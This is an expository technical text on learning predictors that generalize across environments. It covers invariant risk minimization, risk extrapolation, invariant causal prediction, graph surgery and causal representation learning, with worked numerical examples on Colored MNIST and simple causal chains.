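In the three-variable example, a poor choice of invariance condition can favour the wrong feature. The distribution of the symptom X2 given Y is the same in both training environments, while the variance of the cause X1 given Y is 5 in one and 10 in the other. Class-conditional invariance would therefore keep X2, which fails when someone intervenes on it, and reject X1. *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning* (2022) argues more generally that the right condition depends on the causal structure, and that enforcing the wrong one can increase a model's dependence on spurious factors.

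### Invariance by design

These conditions are all ways to learn an invariance from data. Arjovsky and colleagues contrast this with enforcing an invariance the designer already knows, through the network's architecture or data augmentation. A convolutional network, for example, applies the same filters at every position in an image, so it can recognize an object wherever it appears. Augmentation adds altered copies of the training examples and keeps their labels. Someone who knows that the ground is irrelevant can paste the cows onto beaches. Ye and colleagues class augmentation as a method that changes the data, separate from representation learning.

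The strictest way to make a model invariant to an attribute is to remove it from the input. Arjovsky and colleagues did this in a test in which a digit's colour predicts its label during training but is misleading at test time. A model given only greyscale images was 73.5% accurate in training and 73.0% in the test. This is close to the 75% maximum for a model that does not use colour, since a quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong.

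Removing an attribute works only if someone knows which one to remove, and a wrong guess destroys useful information. If augmentation turns digits upside down and keeps their labels, a model can no longer tell a 6 from a 9. Augmentation is also weaker than withholding the attribute, since it encourages a model to ignore the attribute but doesn't prevent the model from using it.

Methods such as IRM don't need anyone to name the attribute, but they do need environments in which its relation to the label varies. The invariance they learn is also only approximate. On the coloured digits, the same output from the IRM model corresponded to slightly different label probabilities in different environments, especially when the output was extreme. Arjovsky and colleagues suspect this happened because few examples produce extreme outputs, which makes small differences between environments hard to estimate.

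## How invariant features are learned from several environments

IRM treats a model as a representation Φ followed by a final classifier w, written w∘Φ. Arjovsky and colleagues state the aim as an optimization problem. Choose Φ and w to

minimize Σ_e R_e(w∘Φ), summed over the training environments e,

subject to R_e(w∘Φ) ≤ R_e(w′∘Φ) for every classifier w′ and every training environment e.

The first line is the ordinary training objective. The second requires w to be the best classifier on the features Φ in each environment separately. If Φ includes the colour of the ground, the best classifier will give green more weight in a country where 90% of the cows stand on grass than in one where 80% do. No single w is then optimal in both countries, so the constraint excludes that representation.

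Whether colour passes the constraint depends on the loss. For a yes-or-no label, *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (2025) points out that the constraint implies that environments agree on which feature values make a positive label more likely than not. If the loss only counted mistakes, "green means cow" would be the best use of colour at both 80% and 90%, so colour would pass. Cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct label, distinguishes 80% from 90%.

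The problem is hard to solve because it has two levels. To check one candidate for Φ, an algorithm must find the best classifier on top of it in every environment, and training a neural network means checking many candidates. The problem is also non-convex, so an algorithm that improves its solution in small steps can get stuck at a poor one.

### From two levels to one

Arjovsky and colleagues reach a practical version in several steps. They start by replacing the constraint with a penalty:

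minimize Σ_e [R_e(w∘Φ) + λ · D(w, Φ, e)],

where D measures how far w is from optimal in environment e, and λ sets how much this counts. With λ = 0 the penalty disappears and only the training loss is left.

An obvious choice for D is the squared distance between w and the environment's own best classifier. This already fails in the three-variable example, where an exposure X1 causes a disease Y, which causes a symptom X2. Let the representation be (X1, c·X2), so that c controls how much of the symptom gets through, and let w = (1, 0), which ignores the symptom. At c = 0 the penalty is zero, as it should be. At any other c, the best classifier has to undo the factor c, which gives the second feature a weight of s/((s + 1)c). The squared distance is then

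(s/(s + 1))² · (1 + 1/c²).

At s = 10, the penalty is about 8,300 for c = 0.01, 1.65 for c = 1 and 0.83 for c = 10. An algorithm that reduces the penalty in small steps would therefore increase c, using more of the symptom, and miss the solution at c = 0.

Arjovsky and colleagues instead measure how badly w violates the equations that define the least-squares solution:

D = ‖E[ΦΦᵀ]w − E[ΦY]‖².

In the example this equals s²c², which is zero at c = 0 and rises smoothly on both sides. The expression between the bars is half the gradient of the squared error with respect to w. The gradient measures how quickly the error would change if someone adjusted the classifier.

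This penalty can be reduced without making the features more invariant. Multiplying all the features by 0.01 and the classifier by 100 leaves every prediction unchanged but makes D ten thousand times smaller. Arjovsky and colleagues prevent this by fixing w and training only Φ. In principle, fixing w doesn't limit the predictions the model can make, because Φ can absorb any change of scale.

The fixed classifier can even be the number 1. For a linear rule with weights v and a convex, differentiable loss, Arjovsky and colleagues prove that v can be split into a representation and a classifier that is optimal in every environment if and only if

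v · ∇R_e(v) = 0 in every environment e.

In other words, multiplying all the predictions by a number slightly above or below 1 would not reduce the error anywhere. In the three-variable example, with weights v1 and v2, the condition becomes

v1² + 2·v1·v2 + 2·v2² + v2²/s = v1 + 2·v2.

With one environment, an ellipse of rules satisfies this. With two, the same rule has to satisfy it at both s = 10 and s = 20. Only the term v2²/s differs between them, so v2 must be 0, and then v1 must be 0 or 1. That leaves the rule that predicts Y from its cause and the rule that always predicts zero. The second has twice the squared error, so the ordinary loss eliminates it. But because the two solutions are separate, the result of training can depend on where it starts.

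The final step extends the penalty from squared error to other losses. The resulting method, IRMv1, is

minimize over Φ: Σ_e [R_e(Φ) + λ · ‖∇_w R_e(w·Φ)‖²], with the gradient taken at w = 1.

Φ is now the entire model, and w is a dummy multiplier that stays fixed at 1 during training. With cross-entropy or squared error, the loss is convex in w, so a zero gradient at w = 1 means that 1 is the best value. Lai and Wang (2024), in *Invariant Risk Minimization Is A Total Variation Model*, caution that deep learning losses are usually not convex in the classifier, so a zero gradient could also mark a maximum.

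When training uses small random batches, the gradient is noisy, and squaring it gives too large a value on average. Arjovsky and colleagues instead multiply the gradients from two separate batches. The noise in the two batches is independent, so it cancels out on average.

### Colored MNIST

Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRMv1 on *Colored MNIST*, the coloured-digit task on which they also trained the greyscale model. They gave the digits 0 to 4 one label and the digits 5 to 9 another, then flipped each label with 25% probability, so the shape of the digit predicts the final label 75% of the time in every environment. They then coloured each digit red or green so that colour matched the final label in 80% of the images in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% in the test environment. Colour is therefore an effect of the label, like the symptom X2.

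The following calculation, which is not from their paper, shows how the penalty works here. It uses two rules, one based only on colour and the other only on shape, each as confident as the pooled training data justify. Confidence is measured in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). Colour matches the label in 85% of the pooled data, which gives log-odds of ln(0.85/0.15) = 1.735. Shape matches it in 75%, which gives ln(0.75/0.25) = 1.099.

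For a rule of this kind, the gradient with respect to the dummy multiplier is the log-odds times the difference between the predicted probability and the true frequency. In the environment with 80% agreement, the colour rule's gradient is 1.735 × (0.85 − 0.80) ≈ 0.087, so the penalty, which is the gradient squared, is about 0.0075. In the other environment, the predicted probability is too low by the same amount, so the penalty is the same. The shape rule's predicted probability is 75%, which is correct in every environment, so its gradient is zero.

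| | Colour only | Shape only |
|---|---|---|
| Loss at 80% agreement | 0.509 | 0.562 |
| Loss at 90% agreement | 0.336 | 0.562 |
| Sum of the training losses | 0.845 | 1.125 |
| IRMv1 penalty per environment | 0.0075 | 0 |
| Loss in the test environment | 1.724 | 0.562 |

The colour rule's training loss is about 0.279 lower than the shape rule's, but its two penalties add up to about 0.015, while the shape rule has none. The shape rule therefore has the lower total of loss and λ-weighted penalty once λ exceeds about 18.6. Making the colour rule slightly less confident would raise this threshold to about 19.5. A rule that gives both labels a probability of 50% also has no penalty, but its summed loss of 1.386 is higher than the shape rule's, so the shape rule has the lower total at any λ.

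A network can also combine colour and shape. Adding a small weight on colour to the shape rule reduces the loss in proportion to that weight, but increases the penalty only in proportion to its square. The best rule therefore still uses colour a little at any finite λ, and λ must be far above 19 for the rule to rely almost entirely on shape. In sample code for a regression problem, Arjovsky and colleagues weight the penalty 100,000 times as heavily as the error.

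Their 2019 results, averaged over ten runs, were as follows.

| Model | Accuracy in training | Accuracy in the test |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Greyscale model | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible invariant model | 75% | 75% |

The ERM figures are close to what the log-odds imply. The log-odds are larger for colour (1.735) than for shape (1.099), so the best rule for the pooled data follows colour whenever the two conflict. That rule is right 85% of the time in training and 10% in the test. ERM's training accuracy was slightly higher than 85%, so the network had probably also memorized some labels.

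IRM recovered most of the accuracy that ERM lost, but it was still about six points below the greyscale model in the test, and its results varied more between runs. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, Krueger and colleagues (2020) repeat the IRM figures in a table and warn that some of the table's results came from tuning settings on the test set. Such results are evidence that good settings exist, but not that a developer could find them without test data.

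Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) applied IRMv1 to text in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*. They used three methods to create a shortcut in each of three datasets (book reviews, news articles and film plots). In the first, the label determined the shortcut. For example, they inserted a word associated with a label before words such as "the", and the inserted word matched the example's label 70% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other. In the second, a hidden third variable influenced both the shortcut and the label. In the third, they selected examples so that the shortcut and label tended to agree.

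When Grunenwald and colleagues reversed the shortcut at test time, IRM was more accurate than ERM in all nine combinations, by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points. On data that resembled the training set, it was less accurate by 2.2 to 11.7 points. The results under reversal are good evidence that the penalty works for several kinds of shortcut, including one on a task where the label causes the text. But the researchers built the environments so that the shortcut varied, and they trained only a linear layer on top of a fixed language model. In practice, the shortcut may not vary across environments, and training may change more than a linear layer.

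### The linear guarantee

Agreement between the training environments is useful only if it carries over to new ones. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that it does in a linear setting (their Theorem 9). The label is

Y = γ·Z1 + ε,

where Z1 contains the invariant features and ε is noise with mean zero that is independent of Z1. A second set of variables, Z2, may be correlated with both Z1 and ε in any way. The model sees neither set directly, only an input X with d dimensions that is a linear mixture of the two, from which some linear function can recover Z1. The data need not be Gaussian, and there need not be a causal graph.

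Let Φ be a matrix of rank r, meaning that it keeps r independent dimensions of the input. The theorem says that if the training environments are diverse enough, then a classifier on Φ is optimal in all of them exactly when w∘Φ is the invariant predictor for every environment, including unseen ones. "Diverse enough" has a precise meaning. There must be more than

d − r + d/r

training environments, and for every non-zero vector x, the vectors E[XXᵀ]x − E[Xε] from the different environments must span more than d − r dimensions.

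If w∘Φ were optimal in every training environment but differed from the true invariant rule, the optimality condition would require Φ to map one such vector from each environment to zero. But Φ has rank r, so it can map only a (d − r)-dimensional space to zero, and these vectors span more than d − r dimensions. Therefore, no wrong rule can be optimal in all the training environments.

With 100 input dimensions, the theorem requires 53 environments for a representation that keeps 50 dimensions, and 101 for one that keeps 10. Few datasets come from that many hospitals or countries. Arjovsky and colleagues call the theorem pessimistic, since two environments were often enough in their experiments. In the three-variable example, d = 2 and r = 1, so the theorem requires four environments, but two already exclude every wrong rule except the one that always predicts zero.

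Arjovsky and colleagues show that almost every set of covariance matrices satisfies the condition on the vectors. Two random halves of one dataset do not satisfy it, because they have the same distribution. Splitting a dataset by an arbitrary variable creates differences, but it can also introduce new spurious correlations and destroy the invariance. The theorem concerns exact expectations, so two hospitals that differ only slightly may satisfy the condition even though measuring the difference could require data from an enormous number of patients.

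Arjovsky and colleagues tried and failed to prove a similar result for nonlinear representations, so the theorem does not cover neural networks, including the one they trained on Colored MNIST. For linear models, they ran simulations with 20 input dimensions and only three environments. In all eight variants, IRM estimated the weights more accurately than ERM and invariant causal prediction (ICP), an older method that searches for the causes of the label. But *A Call for Better Unit Testing for Invariant Risk Minimisation* (Xiao and Madhyastha, 2021) found in similar simulations that IRM did worse than ERM when the true weights were smaller, even though fixing the classifier at 1 should not matter in theory.

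### Comparing losses instead of classifiers

Krueger and colleagues introduced risk extrapolation (REx). The version that worked best for them, *variance risk extrapolation* (V-REx), is to

minimize β · Var(R_1, …, R_m) + Σ_e R_e,

where R_1 to R_m are the model's risks in the m training environments. With β = 0 this is ERM, and a very large β forces the risks to be equal, even if that means doing worse in the easiest environment.

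The word "extrapolation" refers to the fact that a fixed model's risk changes linearly as the data distribution moves along a straight line from one environment to another and beyond. On Colored MNIST, the colour rule's loss rises from 0.336 to 0.509 as the agreement between colour and label falls from 90% to 80%. Each further fall of ten points adds another 0.173, so the loss reaches 1.724 in the test environment, where agreement is 10%, while the shape rule's loss stays constant.

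Minimizing the worst training loss, as group DRO does, would favour the colour rule, whose worst loss is 0.509, over the shape rule, whose loss is 0.562. V-REx adds a penalty, weighted by β, on the variance of the losses across training environments. This variance is about 0.0075 for the colour rule, so the shape rule has the lower V-REx objective once β exceeds about 37. When Krueger and colleagues kept the settings of the 2019 experiment and replaced only the penalty, V-REx reached 71.5% accuracy in training and 68.7% in the test, close to the results for IRM.

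They also prove that equal risks can identify the causes of the label. This requires that the model's inputs include all those causes, that the environments come from interventions on the inputs, and that the label is equally hard to predict at every input. For linear models, three different interventions on each input variable are enough. To see why, suppose an intervention sets the symptom X2 to x. A rule that gives X2 the weight v2 then has a squared error of v2²·x² plus a constant. This error is the same for x and −x, so two interventions can give equal errors even if the rule uses X2. With a third value, the errors can all be equal only if v2 is zero.

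When the noise in the label differs between environments, equal risks and invariant predictors come apart. In the three-variable example, a rule with weights a1 and a2 has a squared error of

s · [(1 − a1 − a2)² + (1 − a2)²] + a2².

This is the same at s = 10 and s = 20 only if the bracket is zero, which requires a1 = 0 and a2 = 1. So the only linear rule with equal risks is the one that uses the symptom as its prediction. Its error is 1 in both environments, while the rule based on the cause has errors of 10 and 20. The symptom rule has a lower V-REx objective than the causal rule at every value of β, because its total error and the variance of its error across environments are both lower. But the symptom rule still fails when someone intervenes on the symptom.

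IRMv1 does penalize the symptom rule. The best weight for X2 alone is 0.95 in one environment and 0.98 in the other, so 1 is not optimal in either. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) therefore requires further conditions before treating the best predictor with equal risks as causal. Krueger and colleagues also report that their method does poorly in simulations where the noise varies between environments. *Risk Variance Penalization* (Xie, Ye and colleagues, 2020) modifies the V-REx penalty to give it a stronger theoretical basis, but it too claims that the modified penalty finds an invariant predictor only under certain conditions.

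V-REx has an advantage when the mix of inputs also changes between environments. For example, the relation between input and label may be the same everywhere, while one environment contains more images of a difficult kind. IRM then has nothing to correct, because the full input is already an invariant representation. V-REx puts more weight on the environment where the model has the higher loss, which can help if the model has underfit those images. If the images are just noisy, the extra weight cannot help, and V-REx may make predictions worse elsewhere to equalize the losses.

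Krueger and colleagues tested this on three versions of Colored MNIST in which the training environments also differed in their mix of classes, digits or shades. V-REx did better than IRM in all three. To check whether poor settings explained the difference, they tried 340 random combinations of settings at each level of imbalance. Where the environments differed most, IRM never beat random guessing, while V-REx did so in 4.4% of the trials for classes, 23.7% for digits and 2.0% for shades. This supports their claim about IRM, but V-REx also failed with most settings.

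### Newer versions of the penalty

Several recent methods keep the basic form of IRMv1 but change how it measures or weights the gradients. Lai and Wang show that, under certain conditions, the IRMv1 penalty is a version of *total variation* that squares the gradients. Total variation measures how much a function rises and falls over its whole domain. Lai and Wang propose averaging the absolute sizes of the gradients and then squaring the average, so that one environment with a steep gradient counts for less. For example, if the gradients in two environments are 0 and 0.2, the average of the squares is 0.02, while the square of the average is 0.01.

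In image processing, the absolute version preserves sharp edges, and Lai and Wang expect it to make the loss less sensitive to changes of environment. However, their derivation assumes that the representation is already uncorrelated with the environment. They justify this by noting that Φ is supposed to extract invariant features, but that is the goal of training and may not be true during training.

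Wang, Lai and Zhong (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Generalization for Total Variation based Invariant Risk Minimization*, address the choice of λ. In their method, OOD-TV-IRM, a second network takes the parameters of Φ as its input and returns λ. The two networks have opposing objectives:

minimize over Φ, maximize over Ψ: E[R] + λ(Ψ, Φ) · (E|∇_w R|)²,

where Ψ stands for the parameters of the second network and both averages run over the environments. The second network can always gain by increasing λ, so the theory assumes that its parameters are bounded. The proof that training converges also relies on step sizes that shrink so fast that their sum is finite. That guarantees that training settles down, but not that it settles on a good solution.

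The method did better than plain IRM in every comparison where Wang and colleagues ran both, although many of the gains are small. In recognizing smiles in CelebA portraits, where smiling is correlated with gender, accuracy in the worst environment rose from 74.1% to 75.6%, with a standard deviation of about two points across ten runs. The gain was larger in predicting the prices of houses built after 1950 from data on houses built earlier, where the mean squared error fell from 0.459 to 0.338. But Wang and colleagues did not compare the method with ERM, so it is unclear from their results whether it improves on ordinary training.

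*Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (Yoshida and Slavakis, 2025) examines training environments that are too similar. It proves that a model with low training loss must also have a low IRMv1 penalty, whichever features it uses. A large network that fits every environment well, partly by using spurious features, will therefore receive little penalty. Similar environments also weaken the penalty on Colored MNIST. If colour matched the label 89% and 90% of the time instead of 80% and 90%, the earlier calculation would give a penalty of about 0.0001 per environment, and λ would have to exceed roughly 2,000 for the objective to favour shape over colour.

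Yoshida and Slavakis's remedy combines IRMv1 with the extrapolation of Krueger and colleagues. Extrapolation needs a quantity that changes linearly as the data distribution shifts, and the square of an average gradient does not. They therefore square the gradient for each example and then average the squares. They extrapolate this average beyond the training environments or, in another version, add its variance across environments to the penalty. They report that the method consistently outperformed other variants of IRM in simulations and on four image datasets.

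The new penalty is no longer zero for an invariant rule, because individual examples have non-zero gradients even when they average to zero. On the original Colored MNIST, it is about 0.23 in each environment for the shape rule, compared with 0.49 and 0.28 for the colour rule. The penalty is still lower for the shape rule but, unlike the original, it penalizes that rule for making confident predictions from a noisy cue.

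## What causal approaches set out to find

The methods described so far return a predictor, whereas causal methods aim to learn how the data arise, in order to answer questions that a predictor cannot. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with heart failure. A predictor can estimate how likely heart failure is, given a patient's blood pressure and other measurements. A question about an intervention is how that probability would change if a doctor persuaded the patient to exercise. A *counterfactual* question is whether a patient who had heart failure would have avoided it by starting to exercise a year earlier, because it concerns what would have happened to one person under conditions that did not occur.

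Causal methods start from different amounts of information. Some start with measured variables and are used to identify the causes of one of them. Others start with the causal graph and use it to find a prediction rule that will still work when the environment changes. The most ambitious start with raw data, such as pixels, and are meant to recover both the variables and the causal relations between them.

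### Finding the causes of the label

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, introduced *invariant causal prediction* (ICP), which looks for the causal parents of a label Y among a set of measured variables. It needs data from at least two environments, but nobody has to know which variables the environments alter. The linear version assumes that some set of variables S* satisfies

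Y = μ + γ·X_S* + ε in every environment,

where μ is a constant, γ contains the weights, and the noise ε is independent of the variables in S* and has the same distribution everywhere. The distribution of the variables themselves can change in any way. If the data come from linear structural equations, the causal parents of Y are such a set as long as no environment changes the equation for Y and no hidden variable influences both Y and its causes.

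ICP tests this condition for every subset of the variables, including the empty one. One version of the test fits a regression to the pooled data and checks whether its errors have the same mean and variance in every environment. ICP then outputs the variables that belong to every subset that passes.

If each test rejects a true hypothesis with a probability of at most α, then

P(output ⊆ S*) ≥ 1 − α.

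With α = 0.05, there is at most a 5% chance that the output includes a variable that is not a parent. This is because the intersection contains only true parents whenever the set of true parents passes its test, and that set fails with a probability of at most α. Mistakes in the other tests don't affect this guarantee, so ICP can test thousands of subsets without the usual correction for multiple testing.

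Peters and colleagues illustrate the test with yeast data, comparing ordinary cells with strains that each lack one gene. The activity of the gene YMR321C varies clearly more among the altered strains, so the empty set fails. Given the activity of another gene, YPL273W, the difference is no longer significant, so the set containing only YPL273W passes. ICP will therefore return YPL273W if every set that passes contains it, and nothing otherwise.

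Despite this guarantee, ICP can still miss parents. With a single environment there is nothing to compare, so the empty set passes and the output is empty. With little data, the tests fail to reject many wrong subsets, which also shrinks the intersection. For linear Gaussian equations, Peters and colleagues prove that ICP can in principle find all the parents if, for every variable except Y, some environment intervenes on that variable alone and sets it to a value other than its usual mean. A single intervention on one parent can be enough if every other parent directly causes that one and the weights do not happen to cancel.

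One of their counterexamples shows what such a coincidence looks like:

A ← noise

B ← −A + noise

Y ← A + B + noise

A and B both cause Y, but A's direct effect on Y cancels its effect through B, so Y is the sum of two noise terms. Fixing A at 0 leaves this sum unchanged. Fixing B at 0 replaces B's noise with A's, which has the same distribution. Y therefore has the same distribution in all three environments, so the empty set passes ICP's invariance test and ICP returns neither cause. Fixing B at 1 instead would shift the mean of Y, and the empty set would fail the test.

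The number of subsets also limits the method. With 20 variables, there are 1,048,576 subsets to test. Assuming that Y has at most three parents reduces this to 1,351. Another option is to select a few promising variables first with ordinary regression, but this weakens the guarantee.

In 100 simulated scenarios with 1,000 datasets each, Peters and colleagues compared ICP with six other procedures. ICP kept the rate of false inclusions at or below the intended 5%, while the rates of all the others reached 40% or more. ICP was best at finding the exact set of parents in 23 scenarios, compared with 54 for LiNGAM, a method designed to exploit non-Gaussian noise. The simulated data came from linear Gaussian equations, which suit ICP's assumptions. With real data, the true causes are rarely available for comparison. *Discussion of Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen* (2016) points out that analysts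 therefore often can't tell whether to trust the output of a causal discovery procedure.

### Two invariant sets

Looking for causes and looking for the best invariant predictor can give different answers on the same data. Take the earlier chain in which an exposure X1 causes a disease Y, which causes a symptom X2, but let only the variance s of X1 change between environments:

X1 ← noise with variance s

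Y ← X1 + noise with variance 1

X2 ← Y + noise with variance 1

The following table shows the least-squares fit for each subset in two environments, s = 10 and s = 20.

| Variables used | Weights at s = 10 | Weights at s = 20 | Error variance at s = 10 / s = 20 | Invariant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 11 / 21 | No |
| X1 | 1 | 1 | 1 / 1 | Yes |
| X2 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.92 / 0.95 | No |
| X1 and X2 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 / 0.5 | Yes |

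A predictor that uses both variables is invariant because X1 and X2 are each a noisy measurement of Y whose precision does not change. *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2021) derives the weights for a more general version of this model. If v_Y and v_2 are the noise variances of Y and X2, the weight is v_2/(v_Y + v_2) on X1 and v_Y/(v_Y + v_2) on X2. Neither weight depends on the variance of X1.

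With enough data, ICP finds that {X1} and {X1, X2} pass its invariance test and returns their intersection, X1, which is the only cause. A method that seeks the most accurate invariant predictor also uses the symptom, X2, because this cuts the error variance from 1 to 0.5. The predictor that uses both variables is better if only X1 ever changes.

The rule based on X1 alone can become the better choice if the equation for X2 changes later. If a new measuring device raises the noise variance of X2 from 1 to v, the error variance of the two-variable rule becomes (1 + v)/4, which is worse than that of X1 alone once v exceeds 3. If the device instead reversed the sign of the symptom, so that X2 ← −Y + noise, the error variance would be s + 2.5, or 12.5 at s = 10. The rule based on X1 would still have an error variance of 1. No one could have predicted this from the two training environments, because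 X2's equation was the same in both.

Adding an environment with the new device would make {X1, X2} fail the invariance test. The best invariant predictor would change, but ICP would still output X1.

ICP is not always safer than IRM. In the earlier version of the chain, the noise in Y also changes between environments, so every subset, including {X1}, fails ICP's test, and ICP returns nothing. IRM can still select X1 because it compares only averages.

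### Predicting from a known graph

In the example, someone who knew the graph and knew that X2's equation might change could have ruled out the symptom in advance. Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim's theory of *transportability* uses such knowledge. It starts from a *selection diagram*, a causal graph with extra nodes pointing to the variables whose equations may differ between environments. With this diagram, one can determine whether data from several environments are enough to answer a question about a particular target environment and, if so, how to combine the data.

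A simple case is an example that Schölkopf and colleagues give, with weather stations in Austria and Switzerland. Altitude affects temperature in nearly the same way in both countries, but the stations are at different altitudes. The extra node therefore points only to altitude. Someone with full records from Austria, but only the altitudes of the Swiss stations, can estimate the distribution of Swiss temperatures:

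P_Swiss(t) = Σ_a P_Austria(t | a) · P_Swiss(a).

The sum runs over all altitudes a.

This calculation needs some data from the target environment. Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria (2018), in *Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift*, look for predictors that need none. In their main example, a model diagnoses lung cancer (T) from chest pain (C) and aspirin use (A). Cancer causes chest pain and aspirin relieves it. Smoking, which the data don't record, raises the risk of lung cancer. It also raises the risk of heart disease, so doctors prescribe aspirin to smokers. Doctors at some hospitals do this more readily than at others, so the selection diagram has an extra node pointing to A.

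One remedy, *graph pruning*, keeps only a set of features whose relation to the label is stable. Here, the only such set is the empty one. Aspirin use is evidence of cancer only because smokers take aspirin, and whether they do depends on the prescription policy. Chest pain depends on aspirin, so its relation to cancer also depends on the policy. The two features together have the same problem, so the pruned model can only predict the overall cancer rate for every patient.

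Subbaswamy and colleagues' method, *graph surgery*, instead predicts as if someone had set each patient's aspirin use directly. The notation do(A) means setting A, as opposed to observing it. Setting A deletes the graph's arrows into A and the joint distribution's factor for how aspirin use arises.

This removes the prescription policy and leaves

P(T | C, do(A)) ∝ P(T) · P(C | T, A).

Both terms are the same at every hospital, and estimating them doesn't require knowing who smokes. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that half of the patients smoke, and that 15% of smokers and 5% of non-smokers have cancer. Among patients with cancer, 80% of those not taking aspirin have chest pain, compared with 60% of those taking it. Among patients without cancer, the figures are 20% and 10%. At the first hospital, 90% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers take aspirin. At the second, these percentages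 are reversed. The table shows the predicted probability of cancer for a patient who takes aspirin and has chest pain.

| Prediction | First hospital | Second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model trained at that hospital, P(T \| A, C) | 49% | 28% |
| Graph pruning, P(T) | 10% | 10% |
| Graph surgery, P(T \| C, do(A)) | 40% | 40% |

The ordinary model is correct at the hospital where it was trained, but one trained at the first hospital would overstate the risk at the second by 21 percentage points. Graph surgery gives the same answer at both. That answer is not exactly right at either hospital, because graph surgery does not use aspirin use as evidence about smoking, but it does still account for the pain persisting despite aspirin.

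Hidden variables can make it impossible to calculate the effect of an intervention from the available data. Subbaswamy and colleagues therefore use the existing ID algorithm, which determines from the graph whether the calculation is possible and, if so, gives the formula. Their method, graph surgery, tries every set of features it could condition on, discards those for which the calculation fails, and picks the one with the lowest error on held-out data. They prove that the result never depends on the changing mechanisms, and that the search fails only when no stable predictor of this kind exists. Graph surgery succeeds wherever graph pruning does, and in some cases where pruning finds no stable set.

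One such case is when the label's equation changes, for instance because lung cancer is more common at some hospitals than others. The method then drops P(T) and predicts in proportion to P(C | T, A) alone. With the invented numbers, the patient's predicted risk becomes 0.6/(0.6 + 0.1), or 86%. This figure is stable across hospitals, but it is far too high if 10% of patients have cancer, because the method assumes that cancer and its absence are equally likely before considering the symptoms.

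All these guarantees rely on a correct diagram. Subbaswamy and colleagues also tested graph surgery on bicycle rentals, using a hypothesized diagram and treating each season in turn as the new environment. It had the lowest error in three of eight tests. They observe that it tends to beat ordinary regression in the seasons where regression does badly. But in one of those four seasons its mean squared error was 54.8, compared with 47.7 for regression, so the evidence for this pattern is weak.

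### When nobody has named the variables

ICP and graph surgery both need variables that are already defined. A photograph provides only pixels, and no single pixel represents an animal's shape. Lu and colleagues point out that ICP fails when each measurement mixes several causal variables, because no subset of the measurements isolates a single causal variable.

In the example with two invariant sets, ICP can fail badly if the analyst observes only the sum O1 = X1 + X2 and the difference O2 = X1 − X2. The best prediction from O1 alone is O1/2, which is the rule with weights 0.5 and 0.5 again, so {O1} passes ICP's test. The set {O1, O2} also passes, while {O2} and the empty set fail. ICP therefore returns O1, which mixes the true cause with a symptom, even though it found the true cause from the same data when it could choose between X1 and X2.

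*Causal representation learning* tries to recover those variables. Schölkopf and colleagues describe the observations O, such as the pixels of an image, as a function of hidden variables S1 to Sn:

O = G(S1, …, Sn)

S_i ← f_i(causal parents of S_i, noise U_i)

The aim is to use the input O to recover the hidden variables, the graph that connects them and the mechanisms f_i. In one proposed neural network for this, an encoder turns an image into values for the noise terms, a middle part applies the structural equations to obtain the hidden variables, and a decoder turns these back into an image. Training adjusts all three parts until the output matches the original image.

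A network can match the data well without having found the right variables. When all the data come from one distribution, infinitely many solutions fit equally well. For example, let S1 and S2 be independent Gaussian variables with mean 0 and variance 1. Then (S1 + S2)/√2 and (S1 − S2)/√2 are also independent Gaussian variables with the same mean and variance. A decoder can easily convert one pair into the other, so we cannot tell from the images which pair is real. If S1 is an animal's shape and S2 is the colour of the ground, each variable in the second pair mixes shape and colour.

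Schölkopf and colleagues propose several ways to narrow down the solutions. One is the *sparse mechanism shift* hypothesis that a small change of environment usually alters only a few of the causal mechanisms. When a finger moves and knocks over an object, many pixels change, but the only mechanism that changes is the one for the finger's position. In the Gaussian example, suppose the variance of S1 rises to 4 in a second environment. Only one variable changes in the original pair, whereas in the rotated pair both variances rise to 2.5 and the variables become correlated, with a covariance of 1.5. The original pair therefore fits the hypothesis better.

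One such change does not exclude every alternative. The pair S1 and S1 + S2, with an arrow from the first to the second, also fits because again only the distribution of the first variable has changed. Preferring the graph with fewer arrows would rule out this alternative, but that preference is an additional assumption.

Another approach uses an extra observed variable, such as the label or the environment. A *variational autoencoder* is a network that learns to compress data into hidden variables and reconstruct the data from them. Lu and colleagues cite a proof by Khemakhem and colleagues that an ordinary variational autoencoder cannot identify the hidden variables. Under further conditions, the network can recover them if the extra variable affects the distribution of each one and they are independent of one another once the extra variable is known. The recovered variables may be in a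 different order, and each may differ from the original by a simple transformation. For example, the network might learn brightness on an unfamiliar scale, but it would not mix brightness with shape.

The assumption of independence is often unrealistic. Schölkopf and colleagues give the example of a fork and a knife, which tend to appear together in pictures. A useful representation should still treat them as separate objects. A method that requires independent variables could not do so, while a causal model can include both objects and represent their correlation through its graph.

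Even with the right assumptions, the variables a method can recover depend on which interventions or changes of environment the data contain. The appropriate level of detail also depends on the task, since an object can be represented by one variable or by several that describe its parts. Schölkopf and colleagues write that full recovery may often be an unreasonable goal. In 2021 they saw no consensus on which aspects of data reveal causal relations, and noted that researchers often lacked efficient and reliable algorithms even for the cases they understood.

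### Methods that combine the aims

*Invariant causal representation learning* (iCaRL), a method by Lu and colleagues, has the same goal as IRM but works by recovering the hidden variables. It first trains a variational autoencoder that uses the label and the environment as extra variables and allows the hidden variables to depend on one another. It then identifies which of the recovered variables are direct causes of the label and trains a classifier on those alone. This splits IRM's two-level problem into separate steps. Lu and colleagues prove that the predictor can generalize even when the representation and the classifier are nonlinear, a case that IRM's guarantee does not cover.

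The proof needs stronger assumptions in return. No unobserved confounder may connect the label, the hidden variables, the observations and the environment, and the hidden variables must produce the observations in the same way in every environment. A new X-ray machine that renders the same lungs differently would violate the second assumption, unless the machine's properties were among the hidden variables.

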